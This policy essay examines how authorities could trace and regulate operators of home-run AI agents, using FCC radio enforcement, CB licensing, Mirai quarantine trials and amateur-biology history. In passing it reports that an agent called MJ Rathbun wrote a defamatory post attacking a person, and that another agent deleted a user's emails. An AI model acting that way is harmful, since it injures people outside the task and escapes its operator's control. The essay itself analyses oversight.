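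For an agent, the chance p that an authority acts on a breach is the product of several other chances. If victims notice half of all breaches and report a fifth of those, somebody traces a fifth of the reported breaches to an operator, and an authority acts on half of the traced ones, p is 1 in 100. Reporting schemes raise the share of breaches that victims report, and identifiers raise the share that can be traced. Nothing does much to expose breaches of rules about what happens inside the home. If an operator skips a required daily review of an agent's work, for example, outsiders see nothing until the agent harms somebody, so p is close to zero for most breaches of this kind.

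The model underestimates how willing ordinary people are to follow rules. Hundreds of thousands of drone owners registered within a month, although the chance of a fine was small. Many hobbyists will follow a rule that is easy to follow and seems fair to them. The model is more useful for predicting what happens when a rule is burdensome or looks pointless.

### How the FCC finds and punishes a station

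Anyone with the right equipment can work out where a radio signal comes from. An FCC agent measures the signal's direction with a directional antenna, drives somewhere else and measures again. The two lines cross on the map near the transmitter, and further measurements narrow the search to one building. After that, a case can go through these steps:

1. The agent asks to inspect the station. Refusing is itself a violation.
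2. The FCC sends a letter. An unlicensed operator gets a warning to stop, and a licensee gets a notice of violation that demands an explanation.
3. If the conduct is serious or continues, the FCC proposes a fine. The operator can contest it before the FCC issues a final order.
4. The FCC can revoke a licence. In the worst cases it can ask the Justice Department to seize equipment or prosecute.

In March 2025, FCC agents from New York traced a radio signal to a house in Brookfield, Connecticut. The owner's amateur radio licence was registered in Naples, Florida, so the licence register alone would have sent the agents to the wrong state. According to the FCC's *Notice of Violation* (2025), he was pretending to talk to another station, under a call sign that belonged to no active licensee, and so broke the ban on one-way transmissions. The agents asked to inspect the station but did not get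 in. The FCC issued the notice in late September, more than six months later. It gave him 20 days to answer under penalty of perjury and imposed no fine.

The second case involved a man with no amateur licence. Licensed amateurs had complained about interference on 146.415 MHz, and in March 2026 FCC agents traced it to a home in Bell, California. The FCC's *Notice of Unlicensed Operation* (2026) reports that they heard the operator say on the air that "Jack is back". The notice, dated May 28, ordered him to stop immediately and gave him ten days to respond. So far he had only been warned, though the notice mentioned fines, seizure of equipment and prison.

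Escalation can take years. ARRL's *FCC Notice of Violation Alleges Malicious Interference, Transmitting Music, Failure to Identify* (2016) describes a licensed amateur radio operator in Burney, California, whose transmissions FCC agents monitored in August and October 2015. He received a notice in July 2016. According to the FCC, an agent returned to Burney in December 2022 and again traced recordings played over other amateurs' conversations to his home. The agency's page *Amateur* lists a proposed fine of $24,000 against him. The proposed fine came more than seven years after the first visits, although the FCC knew his name, address and call sign throughout.

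Refusing an inspection can be fairly cheap. ARRL's *Denying Permission for FCC Station Inspection Nets Florida CBer a $3000 Fine* (2015) reports that the FCC first proposed a $14,000 fine and then reduced it to $3,000. Someone with worse things to hide might choose to pay that much. An inspection would also intrude much more on an agent's operator than on a radio amateur, because the agent's logs are often on the same disk as the operator's private letters.

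The FCC's clearest recent figures are for pirate (unlicensed) radio, where Congress increased the agency's powers in 2020. In the year to September 2025, the FCC proposed ten fines and finalised six, according to the magazine In Compliance. The six totalled more than $5 million, an average of over $800,000. The FCC fined one man in the New York area $920,000 and another $40,000, according to the New York State Broadcasters Association's *FCC Reports Pirate Enforcement Activity to Congress*. From January 2025, the maximum fine was $122,661 a day and $2,453,218 in total, according to the FCC.

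These sums are the fines assessed, and the amounts collected may be lower because few individuals have $920,000. There are also few cases. Radio World's *FCC Updates Congress on Pirate Enforcement* counts 185 actions since 2020, including letters without a fine. The FCC told Congress that pirate stations often go quiet for a while and then return, so it also writes to landlords. It sent 28 letters to property owners and managers in 2025. For an agent on a rented server, the closest equivalent to a landlord is the hosting company.

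### Tracing an agent without a signal

A person who receives an agent's message usually sees only an account name. Intermediaries have more information, but each has only part of what is needed to reach the operator, and what they have depends on where the agent runs.

If an agent runs behind a home connection, a website it used may have logged its internet address, which the internet provider can match to a household if it still has the records. But many providers put hundreds of customers behind one shared address. The provider then also needs the port number to tell them apart, and websites often don't log it. Even a correct match doesn't identify the operator, since the agent may belong to someone else in the household, such as the subscriber's teenager.

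If the agent runs on a rented server, the hosting company's customer could be a person with a credit card, a reseller in another country or someone who paid in cryptocurrency. Moving an agent to a new host is also much easier than moving a pirate radio station's antenna to another roof.

The task is even harder when an agent uses several accounts. It might write code with one, send email with another and post comments with a third. Each company sees one account behaving acceptably, and nobody has a reason to connect them. SentinelLABS and Censys couldn't determine the type of network for nearly a fifth of the model servers they found, even though those servers were openly accepting connections.

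Tracing an agent therefore depends on a chain of requests, usually with a court order for each. If there are four requests and each has a 75% chance of success, the whole chain succeeds less than a third of the time. The 75% is invented, but it is not pessimistic. Radio direction finding, by contrast, needs nobody's cooperation. GAO's *Actions Taken or Needed To Curb Widespread Abuse of the Citizens Band* (1975) reported that FCC teams observed by auditors took up to 60 minutes to find one violator, and called the process slow.

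### Why the United States gave up Citizens Band licences

That audit concerned Citizens Band (CB), a short-range voice service that the FCC had opened to the general public in 1958. Applicants didn't have to take an exam or show that they needed a radio. Growth was modest for years and then very fast, with licences rising from 1.1 million to 1.5 million in the first half of 1975. *C B Radio* (Quello, 1976), a newspaper article by an FCC commissioner, put applications at about 600,000 a month.

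The FCC described CB violations as rampant. In the year to June 1975 it received 31,000 complaints about CB, more than half of all its radio interference complaints. The violation it cited most often the year before was failing to give a call sign. Many people used nicknames such as Silver Fox or Bootlegger instead. Truckers warned one another about police radar, so they had an obvious reason to avoid being identified.

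Nobody knew how many CB radio users were unlicensed. When the FCC inspected trucks with CB radios, it found that nearly 57% of the operators had no licence, but truckers were not typical of all users. The FCC thought about a third of serious violators were unlicensed, while other estimates ranged from 50 to 80%. Congress later put the number among all users at 2 million people, or about 10%, according to *FCC Ready to Set Aside CB License Requirement*, a Washington Post article (Mayer, 1982).

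Enforcement was too limited to change this. The FCC had planned 13 travelling teams but could afford only four. In the year to June 1974 it imposed 1,159 fines, and offenders paid $55,011. There were roughly 1.1 million licences, so this came to about one fine per thousand licences and an expected cost of five cents per licence. A licence cost $20 for five years, or $4 a year, so a user who cared only about money had no financial reason to buy one.

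The law made the incentive worse, because the FCC could fine only people who had a licence. Someone without one normally got a warning letter, and the FCC sent only the most serious cases for criminal prosecution. In the model's terms, B was negative, because getting a licence exposed a person to fines that unlicensed users escaped. An agent registry could easily create the same problem if it made registered operators easy to punish and gave nobody a way to reach the rest.

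The FCC tried several sensible fixes in 1975. It cut the fee to $4 for five years, stopped routinely reducing fines from $100 to $25, and took casual chat off the list of prohibited uses. It also asked Congress for the power to fine unlicensed users. But by 1982, according to Mayer, staff were approving 55,000 applications a month almost automatically, and Congress and the FCC saw few if any benefits in the process. The *Communications Amendments Act of 1982* allowed the FCC to authorise CB without individual licences, and the FCC did so in 1983.

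Mass non-compliance was thus only part of the reason the licence ended. If the 10% figure is right, most users did have a licence by then, but it screened nobody and took up staff time. Users still had to obey limits on power and frequency afterwards, though enforcement stayed weak. *State and Local Enforcement of Regulations Regarding Use of Citizens Band Radio* (House Committee on Commerce, 2000) reported that the FCC investigated CB violations only as a low priority, and Congress passed a law that year letting states and towns enforce some of the rules. Local police can help when an illegal amplifier disrupts televisions down the street, but they are much less useful when an AI agent's victim lives in another country.

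Amateur licensing survived the same reform. An amateur licence brought privileges and recognition on the air, while a CB licence added nothing to a radio that anyone could buy in a shop. Amateurs had also studied for an exam, so a licence was something they had worked for and could lose. The 1982 act let volunteers run amateur exams and monitor the amateur bands, but it also allowed volunteer monitors for CB, so having volunteers can't explain why only amateur licensing survived.

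By these tests, home-run agents look much more like CB. Anyone can download the software, it works just as well without a licence, and operators and agents choose their own names. A compulsory licence for every home agent would probably fail as the CB licence did. A licence tied to something that websites or insurers control might not, because the holder would have something to lose.

### Reaching households with infected devices

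Finding the right household doesn't guarantee that anyone there will act. The best evidence comes from Mirai, a family of malware that takes over devices such as cameras and routers and uses them to look for more victims. For *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019), Çetin, Gañán and colleagues worked with a medium-sized European internet provider with several million customers. The provider learned of infections from Shadowserver, a non-profit that sends network operators daily lists of compromised machines.

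Between November 2017 and April 2018, the researchers randomly assigned 123 infected customers to three groups. They quarantined the first group's connections and also sent these customers an email. When customers in this group tried to browse the web, they saw a page that explained the infection and how to remove it, and they could reach only 41 approved domains, including banks, webmail and sites with security software. The second group got only the email. The third group heard nothing for 14 days.

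| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

Çetin and colleagues counted a customer as clean only if no infection reappeared in the following 21 days. Quarantine was significantly better than no notice, while email made no detectable difference. The abstract's total of 220 customers includes 97 whom the provider had quarantined before the trial, without random assignment. Of those, 88% were clean after 14 days, and five showed signs of infection again in the next five months.

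Surprisingly, 74% of households recovered without being told anything, partly because Mirai doesn't survive a restart, so unplugging a camera removes it. With quarantine, 92% recovered, or about seven more households out of 40. That gain is useful but smaller than the 92% figure alone suggests, and with groups this small the true effect could be quite a bit larger or smaller.

The email result is the more discouraging one for agents. A message from the infected customers' own provider had no measurable effect, even though they had no reason to keep the malware. An agent's operator installed it on purpose and may like what it does. Agents are also built to resume after a restart, so far fewer would disappear on their own.

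Quarantine might work on operators because it is quick, certain and impossible to overlook. In the model, it raises p to nearly one for a household that the provider has identified, so the penalty can be mild. But it also cuts off everyone in the home, including people who know nothing about the agent. The version in the study left webmail open, so an agent that harassed people by email might have been able to continue. Customers could also end the quarantine themselves by filling in a form that said how they had fixed the problem, and the provider withdrew this option only after two quarantines within 30 days. A determined operator could lie on the form or connect the agent through a phone.

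Providers also have little incentive to quarantine customers, which Çetin and colleagues expect will make the practice hard to extend. Noroozian, in *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware*, describes quarantine as effective but costly. The provider in the study never quarantined business customers, mobile customers or customers of its cheaper brand.

### Whether a provider could recognise a misbehaving agent

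Mirai was unusually easy to recognise because an infected device contacting a new address sets the message's sequence number equal to that address. Normal software picks this 32-bit number at random, so a chance match occurs about once in 4.3 billion messages. The researchers detected infected devices without looking inside anyone's traffic, by monitoring about 300,000 unused internet addresses, where almost anything that arrives is suspicious. These addresses revealed about 150 infected customers a day at this provider, but the lists the provider acted on included only around a tenth of them.

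An agent that writes a defamatory post produces ordinary traffic. The internet provider can see that a computer in the house connected to GitHub, when it connected and how much data it sent, but encryption hides the text. The provider could also see connections to an AI company if the agent used a commercial model, but a local model runs without them.

Timing is a possible substitute. An agent that wakes every 30 minutes might stand out in the records, much as Li's method separated regular posters from irregular ones on Moltbook. But email programs, backups and thermostats also check in on a schedule, and a regular pattern doesn't show whether an agent is doing harm. Suppose 100 of a provider's million households have a misbehaving agent. A detector that found all 100 but wrongly flagged 1% of the other households would produce about 10,000 false alarms.

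The provider would have to decrypt the household's traffic to judge what an agent writes. To do that, it would have to install its own security certificate on the customer's devices, which would also let it read bank details, medical messages and passwords. EU net neutrality rules forbid providers to monitor specific content when they manage traffic. Even where the law allowed it, the harm to every customer's privacy would far outweigh the benefit of catching a few rude agents, and the operator could avoid the monitoring by refusing the certificate or using a private network.

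More narrowly, providers could treat an agent as malware when it behaves like malware, for example when it scans for open ports or guesses passwords on thousands of machines. Outside monitors can detect this conduct whether it comes from a worm or an agent. Providers could also scan from outside for exposed control panels like the ones O'Reilly found, without inspecting private traffic. The emails in the Mirai study achieved little, so a notice page that customers have to click through once seems a better way to warn them. Full quarantine would be excessive for a wrong setting that has harmed nobody.

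The second option is to pass on complaints. Since 2015, Canadian law has required internet providers to forward copyright complaints to the customer behind an address. The provider keeps the customer's name secret unless a court orders its release. A similar rule could let a website send a complaint about an agent to an operator it can't name. The operator might ignore the complaint, as owners of devices infected by Mirai seem to have ignored the emails sent to them, but doing so would strengthen the case against the operator if the harm continued.

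### Operators in other countries

Each part of the chain may be in a different country. A victim in Spain might complain about an agent that is active on an American website and runs on a German server that somebody in Brazil rents. The FCC's power to inspect ends at the US border, and no agency has an equivalent power worldwide.

In criminal cases, police can ask a foreign government for evidence under a mutual legal assistance treaty. A US presidential review group reported in 2013 that such requests took about ten months on average. MJ Rathbun ran for only six days after its attack, and many companies delete connection records well before ten months. EU rules due to apply from August 2026 will let authorities in one member state order a provider in another to hand over data, normally within ten days. These rules cover only criminal cases and providers that operate in the EU.

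Countries also disagree about what is unlawful. The post about Shambaugh might be a criminal matter in Germany or Italy, but the United States rarely treats defamation as a crime, and American authorities would have little reason to help with such a case. A victim who wins a civil suit abroad may have similar trouble, because under a 2010 US law, American courts won't enforce a foreign defamation judgment unless the case met American free speech standards or the defendant would also have lost under American law.

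A national licence or registry would bind only that country's residents, and many of the agents that reach them are run by people abroad. Websites can do more, because their rules apply to every visitor. For example, a project maintainer can close an agent's contributions without knowing which country its operator lives in.

### People who set out to evade

Some operators will spend money to avoid being found, and heavy fines can encourage this. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a private network costs $60 a year and cuts the chance of punishment from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. Hiding saves an expected $9 if the fine is $1,000, which is less than the network costs, but $90 if the fine is $10,000. A regulator that raises fines without improving detection may push people who were merely careless into hiding, where nobody can warn them.

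Only an ordinary criminal investigation can deal with operators who intend serious harm, such as those who use an agent to break into networks, extort money, run frauds, stalk or threaten a person, or release malware that spreads by itself. Licences and notices are irrelevant in these cases. Investigators can get warrants, seize servers, follow payments and search a home. They can also wait for the operator to make a mistake. Ross Ulbricht ran the drug market Silk Road behind the Tor anonymity network, and investigators identified him in 2013 partly through an old forum post that contained his personal email address.

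Such work is slow and expensive, so it reaches few people. In the CB era, the government rarely prosecuted users, but prosecution worked well when it was tried. According to GAO, enforcement drives in August and November 1974 led to charges against 29 truckers, all of whom pleaded guilty or lost at trial. Millions of other users could reasonably assume they wouldn't be prosecuted.

The remaining harms are too small for the police to pursue and come from an operator who doesn't want to be found. MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh would probably have been one of them if the operator had stayed silent. No fine or licence condition would have reached that operator in time. GitHub, which hosted the post, could have removed it without knowing whose agent had written it.

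## What oversight costs lawful hobbyists

Hobbyists who obey oversight rules spend time and money doing so, even if the rules never reach operators who stay hidden. Some people will also give up lawful activities because of a rule or the fear of one, which lawyers call a chilling effect. Nobody has measured these burdens for people who run agents at home, but evidence from other hobbies includes decades of amateur radio licence counts and one well-known prosecution in amateur biology.

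### Measuring activity that stops

People who never take up a hobby leave no record, so researchers have to estimate a chilling effect indirectly. One way is to count participants before and after a rule changes. The count has to allow for any trend that was already under way, which researchers often do with an interrupted time series:

Y = a + b × t + c × D + d × D × (t − T)

Y is the number of people taking part in year t, a is the starting level, and b is the yearly trend before the rule changes in year T. D is 0 before T and 1 from then on. The sudden jump at T is c, and the change in the yearly trend afterwards is d. In 2016 the legal scholar Jonathon Penney applied this method to Wikipedia articles about terrorism. Views dropped immediately after the June 2013 revelations about US government surveillance, and the longer trend changed too. The method can show that behaviour changed at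 a certain time, but anything else that happened at that time also affects c and d.

In a 2016 survey for the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, 60% of security researchers cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company to disclose a flaw. This doesn't show how many had actually stopped doing so, and a survey of security researchers misses anyone who has already left the field.

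Researchers can also compare a place that has a rule with one that doesn't. This removes the effects of trends and events common to both, such as a pandemic, but the places usually differ in other ways.

### The end of the Morse code test

The FCC's *Amateur Service Rules* ended the Morse code test for the General and Amateur Extra amateur radio licences in the United States on February 23, 2007. Anyone the test had deterred should then have applied for one. The figures below come from ARRL's *More than 30,000 New Ham Licensees* (2018), *2009 Sees Surge of New Amateur Radio Licensees* and *License Timetable*.

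| Year | New licences | Upgrades | All licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 16,368 | Not given | 662,600 |
| 2008 | 28,066 | 15,501 | 663,564 |
| 2009 | 30,144 | 10,796 | 682,497 |
| 2011 | 24,072 | 10,337 | 702,056 |
| 2014 | 33,241 | 10,556 | 726,275 |
| 2017 | 32,196 | 9,576 | 748,136 |

New licences rose 84% between 2005 and 2009, but the Morse test can't have kept these newcomers out directly, because the Technician licence hadn't required it since 1991. The reform did make that licence more attractive, because the FCC gave all Technicians some shortwave frequencies that only those who had passed a Morse test could use before. It also let people get a General licence without learning Morse.

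Licence upgrades are better evidence. A report forwarded to ARRL's board in Kramer's *VEC report to P&SC* describes a "tremendous and expected spike" in 2007. Upgrades were still high in 2008, then fell by 30% and stayed near 10,500 a year for some time. That looks like a backlog of people who had been willing to study radio theory but not Morse. If 10,500 was the normal level, 2008 had about 5,000 more upgrades than normal. According to ARRL's *Amateur Radio Showing Steady Growth in the US*, the Extra class had no dramatic spike. This makes sense, because General licensees had already passed the Morse test that Extra required.

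The reform's effect on the total number of licences is much less certain. The total fell by about 7,000 a year from 2003 to 2007, then rose by about 9,700 a year to reach 743,000 in 2016. That is 87,000 more than if the total had stayed flat after 2007, and about 150,000 more than if the decline had continued. But the decline would probably have slowed even without the reform, because licences last ten years and many from a boom in the early 1990s were due to expire in the early 2000s. Some of the gain also had other causes. *Amateur Radio Licenses on the Rise* (2014), for example, mentions licences earned through classes for emergency volunteers.

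Germany dropped its own Morse requirement for shortwave in 2003, but statistics relayed by ARRL in 2016 showed that the number of radio amateurs there had been declining since 2002. Removing the test evidently doesn't guarantee growth.

The 1991 reform probably mattered more, because it removed Morse from an entry-level licence. The number of American licences had grown by 3.9% a year from 1985 to 1990, and it grew by 7% a year over the next five years. By 1995 there were almost 100,000 more than the earlier growth rate would have produced. Other changes may have contributed, such as faster licensing from 1994, but tens of thousands of people had probably wanted to use a radio without learning Morse. An exam for agent operators could likewise deter people if it made someone whose agent only sorts email study the rules on payments and public posts.

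### The $35 application fee

In 2020 the FCC set a fee for amateur radio licence applications, which had been free. It had first proposed $50, but ARRL and many individuals objected that this would keep people out of the hobby, according to the FCC's order. The FCC set the fee at $35 because its staff do little work on these applications. The fee took effect on April 19, 2022. According to ARRL's *New FCC Application Fee Will Not Apply to Amateur Radio License Upgrades*, it covers new licences, renewals and personalised call signs. A new licence lasts ten years, so the fee comes to $3.50 a year.

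The number of Technicians then fell, but the decline started before the fee. Witte, in *The Case of The Shrinking Technicians*, dates it to about June 2021 and puts the total loss at 7.2%. That is roughly 28,000 people, based on the 384,145 Technicians that ARRL's *US Amateur Radio Population Grows Slightly in 2018* (2019) reports for the end of 2018. If anything, newcomers who knew about the coming fee should have hurried to apply before it. Witte also mentions that exam sessions closed during the pandemic. Howell, in *The Decline in ARRL Membership and Market Share, 2001-2023*, suggests that many Technicians had needed the licence for a job, for example in a hospital that has since switched to satellite phones. He also notes that total licences fell by a similar amount around 2004, when there was no fee.

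Committed amateurs don't seem to have minded the fee much. From the end of 2019 to the end of 2024, General licences rose by 3% and Extra licences by 4%, although their holders pay the same $35 to renew. Witte suspects that the fee mainly puts off "dabblers", who see little reason to renew a licence they hardly use. Greiner (2024), in *U. S. Amateur Radio Data*, also attributes the fall among Technicians to people not renewing, since the higher classes didn't grow by a matching amount. Some of these people may have given up radio years earlier. Greiner describes a 2016 mailing to 238 licensed amateurs from which 62 letters came back, and the names suggested that most of those people had died.

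In Britain, where an amateur radio licence is free online, the national radio society reported more exam candidates in 2024 than before the pandemic (RSGB, 2025). This is only weak evidence that the American fee did some harm, because exam candidates and licence holders are different groups, and entry numbers also swing without any new obstacle. For example, new American licences fell by a fifth between 2009 and 2011. The fee's effect was probably small, and the available counts can't separate it from the other causes.

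Neither episode can show whether the exam itself keeps people away, because the exam was in place throughout and there is no earlier period without it to compare. The radio amateur ab2zi (2025) says in *The Case for Deregulating Amateur Radio* that it does, but offers no data.

### The prosecution of Steve Kurtz

On May 11, 2004, Steve Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, New York, woke to find that his wife had died in her sleep. He called emergency services. The police noticed laboratory equipment and dishes of bacteria, which Kurtz used in art about biotechnology, and alerted the FBI. Agents detained him, searched his home and took his computers, books and equipment. His wife had died of heart failure, and the bacteria were common strains used in teaching laboratories.

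A federal grand jury indicted Kurtz and Robert Ferrell, a geneticist who had obtained bacteria for him, for mail and wire fraud. Prosecutors never charged Kurtz with terrorism. The bacteria had cost $256, and the charges carried up to 20 years in prison. Ferrell, who had suffered strokes while the case was pending, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and received a $500 fine. In April 2008, almost four years after the indictment, a judge dismissed the charges against Kurtz because the allegations, even if true, did not amount to a crime.

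Nobody had counted amateur biologists before 2004, so it is hard to tell how many people the case discouraged. Kurtz kept working, and his art group released a film about germ warfare in 2006. The movement also grew after DIYbio.org began in 2008, and by 2013 the community had several thousand members. More people might have joined without the prosecution, but there is only scattered testimony that fear changed what amateurs did. In 2014, for example, a bee enthusiast asked a mailing list whether a DNA order would lead to blacklisting, but didn't mention Kurtz.

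The case is still a warning for anyone who writes rules for agents. Prosecutors used a general fraud law, so Kurtz could not have avoided the charge by following a rule for amateur biologists. Computer crime law could frighten agent hobbyists in a similar way. Because it requires intent, it is hard to convict someone whose agent unexpectedly breaks into a booking system, but a hobbyist who is acquitted has still lost years and legal fees to the case. A short, clear rule could therefore deter fewer people from lawful activity than having no rule, provided that prosecutors respected it.

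### What codes and official contact gained for biologists

Oversight can also help a hobby. The Wilson Center's *Community Ethics for DIYBio's Survival* describes how the movement used its codes and shared laboratories to counter the press's portrayal of amateur biologists as lone wolves in basements. The FBI's outreach also gave the movement's leaders some official recognition. In Europe, where genetic modification requires a licensed laboratory, the Waag Society in Amsterdam ran a workshop called "Do-It-Yourself Genetics for Dummies", which amateurs could join without getting their own licence. Germany's rules on kits, however, left little room for doing the same work at home.

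These gains went mostly to organised groups. Someone working alone in a garage had nobody to make the introduction. Similarly, official contact with OpenClaw's maintainers would do little to help a user if the police came to their door.

Recognition can also change what a group does. Murray and Santos (2022), in *Community Bioethics*, drew on their work with the Open Insulin Project, whose volunteers are trying to make insulin production more widely available. They argue that when community biologists set up formal ethics rules, they risk copying the features of institutions they had criticised. An online club for agent hobbyists could face the same problem if it added committees and forms to please a regulator. Members who joined for the informality might leave even though no official had told them to stop.

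### What agent hobbyists stand to lose

Privacy is probably the clearest benefit of running an open-weight model at home. An agent that sorts email reads medical letters, bank notices and messages from friends. With a local model, no AI company receives them. A rule that required operators to send their full logs to a registry would remove much of this benefit and expose the people who write to them. A rule that let operators keep their logs at home unless a court asked for them would reduce privacy far less.

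**Disabled people** could benefit from home agents more than most. An agent can fill in a badly designed form for a blind person, or make a long series of clicks for someone who has trouble using a mouse. There are no good figures on how many people use home agents this way. But a site that bans all agents would shut them out, and requiring approval for every click would bring back the work the agent was meant to remove. A single approval before the agent submits the form would be much less of a burden.

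**Security research** often looks like misuse. O'Reilly had to search for exposed control panels in order to warn about them, and Shapira and colleagues deliberately tried to make their agents misbehave. Researchers need uncensored models and unsafe settings for this kind of work. Banning them would mostly hinder people who publish what they find, because attackers can get altered models anyway. An exemption for universities wouldn't be enough, since hobbyists also find flaws.

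**Learning** is harder to value. Someone who builds an agent at home learns how models fail and may later use that knowledge at work. A rule covering only agents that contact strangers would still let beginners experiment on an isolated computer.

**Volunteers who write free software** could stop publishing it if they were held responsible for what others do with it. In 2023 the Python Software Foundation, which supports the programming language, warned that the EU's draft Cyber Resilience Act could make it liable for code it gave away. The final law exempts non-commercial open-source software and puts lighter duties on the foundations that support it. This suggests that lawmakers can protect volunteers by defining commercial activity carefully.

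The recent political debate about open weights has focused more on companies than on private users. The White House's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025, for example, supports open models partly because businesses and governments have sensitive data that they can't send to an outside provider, as households do too. Montana's "right to compute" law of April 2025 goes further. It allows state and local government to restrict the private use of computers for lawful purposes only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A Montana licence requirement for every home agent would have trouble meeting that test. A requirement only for agents that act on strangers would have a better chance, since it is narrower and protects other people.

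### What a licence would cost per incident prevented

The cost of a licence for each incident it prevents is

(N × h × w) ÷ (y × I × r)

N is the number of operators covered, h the hours each spends on study and the exam, and w the value of an hour. The licence lasts y years. I is the number of harmful incidents a year among these operators, and r is the share the licence prevents.

All the inputs below are assumptions. OpenClaw has three million monthly users, but an unknown share of them run open-weight models at home, so the figure of one million operators is a guess. The number of incidents is also a guess, and it is high compared with the handful on public record.

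| | Licence for every home agent | Licence only for unreviewed action on strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Operators covered | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Hours per licence | 10 | 10 |
| Length of licence | 5 years | 5 years |
| Value of an hour | $30 | $30 |
| Cost per year | $60 million | $6 million |
| Incidents per year | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Share prevented | 20% | 20% |
| Incidents prevented per year | 1,000 | 800 |
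| Hours per incident prevented | 2,000 | 250 |
| **Cost per incident prevented** | **$60,000** | **$7,500** |

If an average incident costs its victim $20,000, the broad licence costs three times as much as it saves, while the narrow one saves more than it costs. The narrow licence is eight times as efficient because it covers 10% of the operators and 80% of the incidents. That ratio is more reliable than the dollar figures because it doesn't change with the value of an hour or the total number of incidents. But it depends on the guess that most harm to others comes from a small group of agents. The recorded cases fit this guess but are too few to confirm it.

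A 20% reduction may also be optimistic. Yue understood the risks and still lost her emails, and many careless people would never take the exam. If the licence prevented only 2% of incidents, the narrow version would cost $75,000 per incident prevented and would no longer be worthwhile. The calculation leaves out the cost of running the exam and the value of what people give up to avoid taking it.

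### Whether rules drive away the careful

A rule can reduce the number of hobbyists without reducing harm much if careful people quit and careless ones ignore it. Suppose that 80,000 of the 100,000 operators under the narrow licence are careful and cause 800 incidents a year, while the other 20,000 cause 3,200. If a tenth of the careful operators quit and the careless ones carry on unlicensed, the hobby loses 8,000 people, or 8% of its operators, but incidents fall by only 2%, from 4,000 to 3,920 a year. The number of incidents per operator therefore rises slightly.

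There is little direct evidence that this happens. Mehlman and colleagues feared that strict rules would push biologists into secrecy, but this was a prediction. A commenter named Guse also predicted, in a comment to the FCC, that charging businesses for construction notices would mean fewer filings and leave some stations operating without a valid licence. The FCC dropped that charge, but only because it found the cost hard to calculate. There is firmer evidence of people moving in South Korea, where some internet users switched to foreign sites after the country required real names, but it doesn't show that they had been more careful than the people who stayed.

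Amateur radio offers some evidence against the worry. If Witte is right about the dabblers, the fee mainly drove away people who had little interest in radio. But people who let a radio licence lapse have usually stopped transmitting, while an agent can keep running after its operator has lost interest and is unlikely to read its posts. If a fee led such operators to give up their licences but leave their agents running, a registry would lose track of the operators it is most important to reach.

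Governments could find out whether a rule drives away careful hobbyists by collecting data before they introduce it, which nobody did for amateur biology. Framework developers could publish monthly figures for new installations and for how many users keep approvals switched on, using data only from people who agree to share it. If a licence then reduced both installations and the share of users with approvals on, that would suggest careful operators were leaving first.
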